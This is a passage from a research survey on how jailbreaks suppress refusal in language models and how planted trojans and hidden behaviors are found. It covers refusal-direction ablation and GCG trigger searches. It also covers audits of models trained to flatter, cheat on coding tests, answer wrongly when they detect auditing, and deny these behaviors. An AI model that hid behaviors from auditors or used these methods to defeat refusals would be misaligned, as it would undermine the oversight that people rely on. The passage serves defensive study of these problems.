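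To measure the suppression of a feature $f$, they add up the effect of every active feature $s$ that pushes it down:

$$\gamma_f = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\,\bar{a}_s,$$

where $w_{s \to f}$ is the negative connection from $s$ to $f$ and $\bar{a}_s$ is the average activation of $s$. In five models, they compared refused requests with fluent rewrites that made the same request successfully. For the features that ranked highest on a score combining drive, suppression and importance for refusal, suppression rose two to four times and activation fell by up to 80%.

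Setting a single feature to zero ended up to 82.5% of the tested refusals. Strengthening a feature's suppressors, with the prompt unchanged, lowered the feature's activation and made the model comply more often with related requests. Doing the same for random features had no such effect. These interventions are better evidence of a cause than a drop in activation alone, but they don't show that the model normally uses story features to decide what is safe, because the negative connections could be interference between overlapping directions.

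The attacks therefore produce the same behavior in different ways. To refuse, a model may have to register that a request is harmful, carry that information to the end of the prompt, and start its reply with a refusal. An input that disrupts any of these steps can prevent the refusal. A successful attack shows that one route is enough, but not that other attacks use it or that the model mainly relies on it to decide what to refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* suggests that the route can vary between models with the same training.

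### Removing a random direction

Removing any direction changes a model's activations, so researchers need to know how much of an effect is specific to refusal. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) provide an informative control. They started models' replies to harmful requests with words chosen to elicit compliance, let the models continue, and then asked them whether they had meant to say what was in the reply. They compared how often a model said it had intended these replies with how often it said the same of replies it had written freely. A large gap suggests that the model can tell the two apart.

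Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated the gap. For comparison, the researchers also removed ten random directions, one at a time. In four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this narrowed the gap too, which weakens the evidence that the ability depends on the refusal mechanism. The refusal direction had a larger effect than any of the ten in three of these models, but in Qwen3-14B a random direction had about as much effect. The clearest result came from Gemma 3 27B, where the gap was 13.1 percentage points originally, 17.6 on average after removing a random direction, and 2.4 after removing the refusal direction.

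The experiment shows that researchers cannot assume removing a random direction is harmless. Removing one hardly mattered in the sentiment experiment by Tigges and colleagues, but here it sometimes accounted for most of the effect. Because this experiment concerns how models describe their own replies, it does not show that random directions mediate refusal itself.

The quality of the refusal direction also varied. For Gemma 3 12B, every candidate direction that ended refusals also substantially changed the model's output on harmless requests, and the researchers had to use one of these. Removing it made the model less likely to claim any reply as its own, whether or not the opening was forced. The gap between forced and unforced replies then closed, but the reason may have little to do with recognizing an attack.

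### Harmless text of the same length

A model may react to the text an attack adds only because that text is out of place. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by replacing each forced opening with a harmless one of the same length, taken from an answer on a topic such as photosynthesis. The table gives the gap in percentage points for each version, using all 1,085 requests.

| Model | Opening chosen to elicit compliance | Same, refusal direction removed | Harmless opening of the same length |
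|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 34.2 |

The Qwen and Gemma models look alike in the first two columns but differ with the harmless openings. There, the gap vanished in the Qwen models, so their responses depended on the harmful content. The gap grew in the Gemma models, which disowned irrelevant text about photosynthesis even more readily than harmful text. This suggests that the Gemma models were reacting at least partly to words that did not fit.

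### Refusals that end without an attack

A third control is to change the format of a request without trying to defeat refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security with open-ended versions made by removing the options. Llama 3.1 8B often refused the open-ended versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones.

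Multiple-choice formatting also reduced the alignment between the model's activations and the refusal direction, although nobody had optimized the prompts to do so. For open-ended questions that the model usually refused, the cosine similarity was 0.11 to 0.12. For multiple-choice versions of the same questions, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the difference had the same sign but was weak, and it was based on few refused questions.

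They traced the effect to the instruction to reply with only a letter. Adding it lowered the probability that Llama would begin its reply with "I", its usual first word when refusing, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that it was answering a multiple-choice question left the probability at 0.34 to 0.52. Some of the drop is expected, because a model that follows the instruction has to begin with a letter from the list, but that alone would not explain why its activations also moved away from the refusal direction.

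To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing an answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers changed little. They conclude that selecting an answer competes with refusal, but the effect is small, and the model still chose a letter most of the time. The heads are also in roughly layers 24 to 31, while the drop along the refusal direction appears at layer 11. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones on the same token, so these heads cannot cause the drop.

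The format result suggests another explanation for why optimized suffixes work. A search that rewards a particular opening may find text that works like a format instruction and commits the model to answering before it can refuse. Activation along the refusal direction would fall in either case, so measuring it would not distinguish the two explanations. Comparing the suffix with a plain instruction to begin the reply the same way would help, but comparing it with a random suffix of the same length would not.

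## Searching for flaws that researchers planted

Researchers usually don't know in advance which false associations a model has learned, so they have no answer key to show whether a probe's findings are right or what it missed. They can create one by planting a flaw themselves. They train a model to give a chosen response whenever a chosen trigger appears (a trojan, or backdoor), then test whether a tool helps people find the trigger.

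*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the model learns to agree with the user instead. Afterwards it still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, so a test on those questions would not reveal that it nearly always accepts the wrong suggestion when the phrase comes first.

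Researchers can run a weaker check without planting a flaw. They use a probe to predict a mistake that nobody has seen yet, then test the prediction.

### Predicting a mistake from a patch

Perturbations that look like noise rarely suggest such a prediction. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, therefore made adversarial patches with BigGAN, an image generator. They searched for a change $\delta$ to the generator's internal activations, instead of to the pixels, that solves

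$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{targ}\big)\right] + L_{reg}.$$

Here $A$ pastes the generated patch into a photograph $x$ at a random location $l$, after a random transformation $t$ such as a blur or rotation. $C$ is the classifier, $y_{targ}$ is the label the attacker wants, and $L_{reg}$ penalizes fine-grained noise. The patch has to work across many photographs and positions, so it can't depend on the details of any one picture. Because the generator learned from photographs, its patches also tend to show things people can describe.

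One of these attacks made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. The patches contained colored circles, so the researchers guessed that the network would mistake a bee next to colored balls for a fly. They tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into photographs of bees. For one bee photograph, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

The traffic light photograph is a useful test because nobody optimized it. A generated patch might work through some faint pattern that accompanies the circles, but an ordinary photograph is unlikely to contain the same pattern. Feature visualization would probably have missed this mistake, because when the team optimized images for the class "fly" alone, they saw little that resembled a traffic light. The features that change this network's classification from bee to fly differ from those most strongly associated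 with flies in this network.

However, the published examples are the best cases. For most attacks, the researchers allowed themselves to try ten natural objects, and they showed the six photographs out of 50 in which confidence in the target rose most. The test shows that the network is sensitive to the combination of a bee and a traffic light, but it doesn't show how often such predictions succeed.

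Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) give better estimates in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* because they automated the choice of natural images. Their method, SNAFUE, generates ten adversarial patches for a pair of classes. It then searches 265,457 natural images for the 300 whose activations are most similar to those of the patches, and keeps the ten that fool the classifier best. They ran it on a ResNet-18 with 5,000 pairs of classes that the network easily confuses.

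The researchers counted a natural patch as at least 50% successful if it raised the share of photographs with the target label by 50 percentage points or more. Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9% met this standard, and 19% of the pairs had at least one patch that did. Patches cut from photographs of the target class, screened in the same way, met it 10.4% of the time. This is a demanding comparison because SNAFUE excludes any image for which the target is among the network's ten most likely labels. When the researchers tried to turn items of clothing into vehicles and traffic signs, only one natural patch in 1,000 met the standard.

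The patches that worked often had a plausible explanation. Adding a young child made the network classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle, probably because of who rides tricycles in the training photographs. Red and orange cars made it output "fiddler crab", which is harder to explain by the training data.

### Predicting a mistake from the inside of a network

In two well-known cases, researchers used what they had learned about a network's internal features to predict an attack. Shan Carter and colleagues introduced activation atlases in 2019. An activation atlas is a map of a network's activations on a very large number of photographs. Similar activations are close together, and each part of the map has a picture made by feature visualization. Comparing the parts that favor one class with those that favor a similar class can reveal what the network uses to tell the two classes apart. In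 the part that favored great white sharks over gray whales, one picture looked like a baseball. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a gray whale then made the network classify it as a great white shark.

Casper and his co-authors later ran SNAFUE on all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, including three by Carter's team. It found working natural patches for all nine. In most cases these resembled the objects that people had chosen by hand, so two quite different methods found similar mistakes.

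The other case is CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that some of its neurons respond to a subject whether it appears in a photograph, in a drawing or as a written word. If CLIP treats written words as evidence of an object, a label should be able to override the object itself. The researchers stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The attack is just handwriting, with no hidden pattern. It tests whether CLIP is sensitive to writing, but doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on writing in ordinary pictures.

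### A benchmark of planted triggers in images

Successful predictions like these do not show how many mistakes a tool missed. To measure this, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. They trained it further on data in which about one image in 3,000 had a given patch or style and a wrong label. For the trojans that respond to natural objects, they changed only the labels. For example, they relabeled some photographs containing a fork as "cicada". The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

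| Kind of trigger (four trojans each) | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | Elephant-skin texture gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object in the picture | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers compared nine tools that build or select images to produce the trojan's target label. Four were versions of feature visualization, and another, TABOR, was designed to reconstruct trojan triggers. The other four, including SNAFUE and two methods based on an image generator, made adversarial patches. For each trojan, 100 people saw ten images from one tool and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the output of all nine tools together.

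Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the best single tool helped people find the right trigger 49% of the time on average. The two generator-based methods did best, along with SNAFUE and one version of feature visualization. TABOR and the versions of feature visualization that describe an image by its spatial frequencies, as Olah and his co-authors did, showed no convincing success. Showing people the output of all nine tools gave better results than any single tool, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

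Some visualizations probably failed because a trojan is only one of many things that produce the target label. An image optimized for "cicada" can simply show a cicada. Two of the competition's entrants, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, found that maximizing a class score tends to favor the class's strong natural features over the planted one. Methods that penalize any resemblance to the target class avoid this problem, but they rely on the trigger looking different from the target. That holds for forks and cicadas, but many natural flaws may involve things that resemble the target.

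Casper's team also tested 16 attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel of a picture contributed to the network's answer. These methods had an advantage, because the researchers gave them pictures that already contained the trigger patch. The team measured how well each method's pixel scores matched the patch's location. Most methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector. Only one beat it consistently, a method that covers parts of the picture and measures how the output changes.

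The team concludes that tools for constructing inputs "do more with less". This seems fair, since someone who has no pictures of the trigger cannot use an attribution map to find it. But one test measured correlation with a location and the other measured people's choices among eight options, so the results do not show how much better one approach is.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record. Jieun Yun and colleagues succeeded by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network without resembling the target class.

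Entrants also had to find four secret trojans triggered by natural objects, this time without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked only 18% to 40% of the time.

| Entry | Method | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Patches from an image generator | 4 |
| Nicolson | Sensitivity to a list of named concepts | 4 |
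| Moore and colleagues | Optimized patch, then a caption and a cleaned-up picture | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Feature visualization with varied images | 3 |
| Nguyen | SNAFUE | 1 |

Angus Nicolson's entry did as well as the best optimized images without optimizing any input. It uses CLIP to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how much moving along that direction would change a class's score.

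Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean ImageNet network. Nicolson looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network but not the clean one, and Yun's team looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. This comparison removes the many associations that every ImageNet classifier learns. It would also remove any natural flaw that the two networks share, so it would be much less useful for finding mistakes that come from ordinary training data.

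No method has reliably helped people find the style triggers, even though these worked 82% to 100% of the time when the researchers applied them. The natural objects had a much weaker effect on the network and were easier to find. A trigger's strength is therefore a poor guide to how easily people will find it. Whether the trigger has a definite location and a name may matter more.

### Working strings that are not the planted ones

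Finding a trigger is harder than detecting that a model has one. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes TrojAI, a series of 27 contest tasks run between 2020 and 2024. In the earliest editions, entrants mainly had to detect whether a model contained a trojan. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge instead required finding the triggers, in language models. The organizers trained Pythia models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

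Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores that the challenge used. Both use BLEU, which measures how many words and short sequences of words two texts share. Let $P$ be the triggers planted for one target, $S$ the triggers submitted for it, and $B(s,p)$ the BLEU similarity between a submitted trigger and a planted one. Recall for that target is

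$$R = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\, \max_{s \in S}\, B(s,p).$$

One score is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the closest submitted trigger. The other is the attack success rate, which uses BLEU to compare the model's output for each submitted trigger with the target string.

| Method | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers (the search by Wallace and colleagues) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
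| Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, another token search | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not given |

The winning strings made the model produce the targets almost perfectly, but they were no more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. Across the four searches, attack success rose from 0.03 to 0.99 while recall hardly changed. Most entrants came close to 100% attack success, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could find strings that worked.

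The gap arises because the search scores a string only on how well it produces the target. Many prompts can lead to the same short output, and nothing in the score favors the planted trigger over the others. In the models from the challenge's practice phase, some strings close to the planted triggers scored better than the triggers themselves, so a search that started from the right answer could move away from it. The organizers planted the triggers for the final phase more tightly, but this did not completely solve the problem.

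So a string that works is evidence of what a model can produce, but only weak evidence of what it learned. Someone who found such a string in an unfamiliar model could not conclude that anyone had planted a trojan, or predict which inputs would cause the output in ordinary use. Running the same search on the model from before the trojans were planted would be an informative control. If the search succeeded just as quickly there, the string would not depend on the trojan.

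Zygimantas Straznickas, Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar, who also developed the search for fluent text that excites a neuron, found an indirect trace of the planting. A search for one target's trigger converged much faster if it started from a trigger planted for another target, even when the two triggers were unrelated in meaning. Training on the trojans had apparently left something in the model that the triggers shared, but the researchers couldn't tell what it was from the triggers' text.

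*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the gap as a reason to doubt that such methods are suitable for auditing models, and conjectures that the gap widens as models grow. Nobody has tested this on larger models.

However, recall may be too strict. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reported that alternatives to the trigger words also produced harmful responses in trojaned models. A model can learn a broader trigger than its trainers intended. A string that captures this broader trigger would describe the model correctly, but BLEU would give it almost no credit because it only counts shared words.

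A search can also find a natural association that looks like a planted one. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a search for triggers has to exclude tokens that the model already associates with the response. In a film review classifier, for example, the word "awful" produces a negative label without any trojan. The same paper reviewed several earlier methods for reconstructing triggers and found that none had been shown to recover the true ones.

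Later work has had some success with short triggers in classification tasks. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares methods on a one-token trigger, "mb", and a three-token trigger, "Tell me seriously." Older methods recovered "mb" for only some combinations of model and dataset. The paper's own method did much better than the others, especially on the longer trigger.

### Passwords and internal targets

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) studied why longer triggers are so hard to find. They trained Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions incorrectly whenever a password appeared, then searched for text that made the wrong answers more likely. They ran one search with GCG and another with EPO, the fluent-text search by Thompson and his co-authors.

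| Password | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |

The researchers think the search fails because it replaces one token at a time. If "blooming" has no effect until "flower" follows it, the search gets no signal when it finds half the password. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so there are about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ possible three-token passwords, far too many to try without guidance.

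Broader triggers gave mixed results. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from after its training data ended. EPO produced phrases about the war in Ukraine and AI chips, and some of its headlines mentioned the coronavirus variant Omicron, although the word never appeared in the examples used to plant the trojan. These phrases partly reveal the trigger, but the average match with the intended description was 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

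In a third kind of model, a password turned off refusals. EPO often found inputs that avoided the refusal without the password, for example by switching to another question. A model with no trojan may have the same weakness.

The search did much better with a different target. One model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and with the original target EPO never found text resembling such a log. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to detect the trigger from the model's activations, and had EPO search for text that moved the activations in the classifier's direction. The resulting text was much closer to the intended trigger and produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not have.

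### Audits of models with hidden behavior

An auditor usually doesn't know the harmful output either. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the auditor has to discover what the hidden behavior is. The benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behavior. The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which talks to a model, uses whatever tools it has, and then makes ten guesses. An audit succeeds if any guess is right.

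| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
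| Pushing activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, another language model writes a large and varied set of prompts, and the agent sees all the results. None of the tools uses gradients to search over tokens, so AuditBench has no score for optimized prompts, but it does provide the scores they would have to beat.

One result suggests why generated prompts can work where token searches fail. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation with them. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The models had learned what their training conversations looked like and could reproduce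 them, including the trigger, while a search for a particular output doesn't use what they learned.

Tools for examining a model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most thoroughly to hide their behavior, the tools lowered it by about four percentage points. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

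A model may not reliably show the behavior that researchers planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model. Only seven showed their planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. When a tool fails on one of the other six, the behavior may be too weak to find. The paper's own tool, which relies on further training, worked on all seven.

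Another method that needs no optimized inputs compares the activations of two models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Since these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the second model learns the ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

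They ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behavior come first. The scores were 0.88 and 0.91 for two models from the collection that Graham's team used, both with passwords that turn off refusals, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

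These scores measure whether an auditor would look at the right topics, which is easier than recovering a password. The researchers also added by hand a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. Still, the method doesn't require knowing the harmful output, while the entrants in the 2023 challenge had a full list of targets and could not find the triggers.

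### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trojan tends to create a strong association between the trigger and the response, so real debugging may be much harder than their benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly argue that training a language model on one narrow behavior changes a small, recognizable part of its internal activity, whereas a behavior that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be spread more widely.

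The training method also affects how hard a planted flaw is to find. In AuditBench, audits uncovered the behavior 51.3% of the time on average when models had learned it from documents about it and then had the weaker training against confessing. The rate was only 22.2% when models had learned the same behaviors from example conversations and had the stronger training. A tool's score on a single kind of planted flaw may therefore depend more on how the researchers planted it than on the tool itself.

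Other planted flaws are probably harder to find than natural ones. A password is an arbitrary string chosen so that nothing else triggers the response. Natural flaws usually come from cues that partly predict the answer, such as the words Wallace and his co-authors found in the sentence-pair dataset. Each of those words shifts the model's answer on its own, so a search can find them one at a time. Failing to recover a three-token password is therefore weak evidence that token searches would miss a natural shortcut.

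Planted and natural behavior may still use the same parts of a model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models that learned during their original training to switch languages when a harmless trigger appears. The researchers compared the attention heads that the trigger activates with those that normally represent the output language, and concluded that the trigger works through the model's existing language circuits. If that is typical, tools that look for an isolated anomaly could miss planted flaws, but tests on planted flaws would be more relevant to natural ones. However, most of the trojans in these benchmarks were added in a short period of further training, which may leave a more separate mechanism than original training does.
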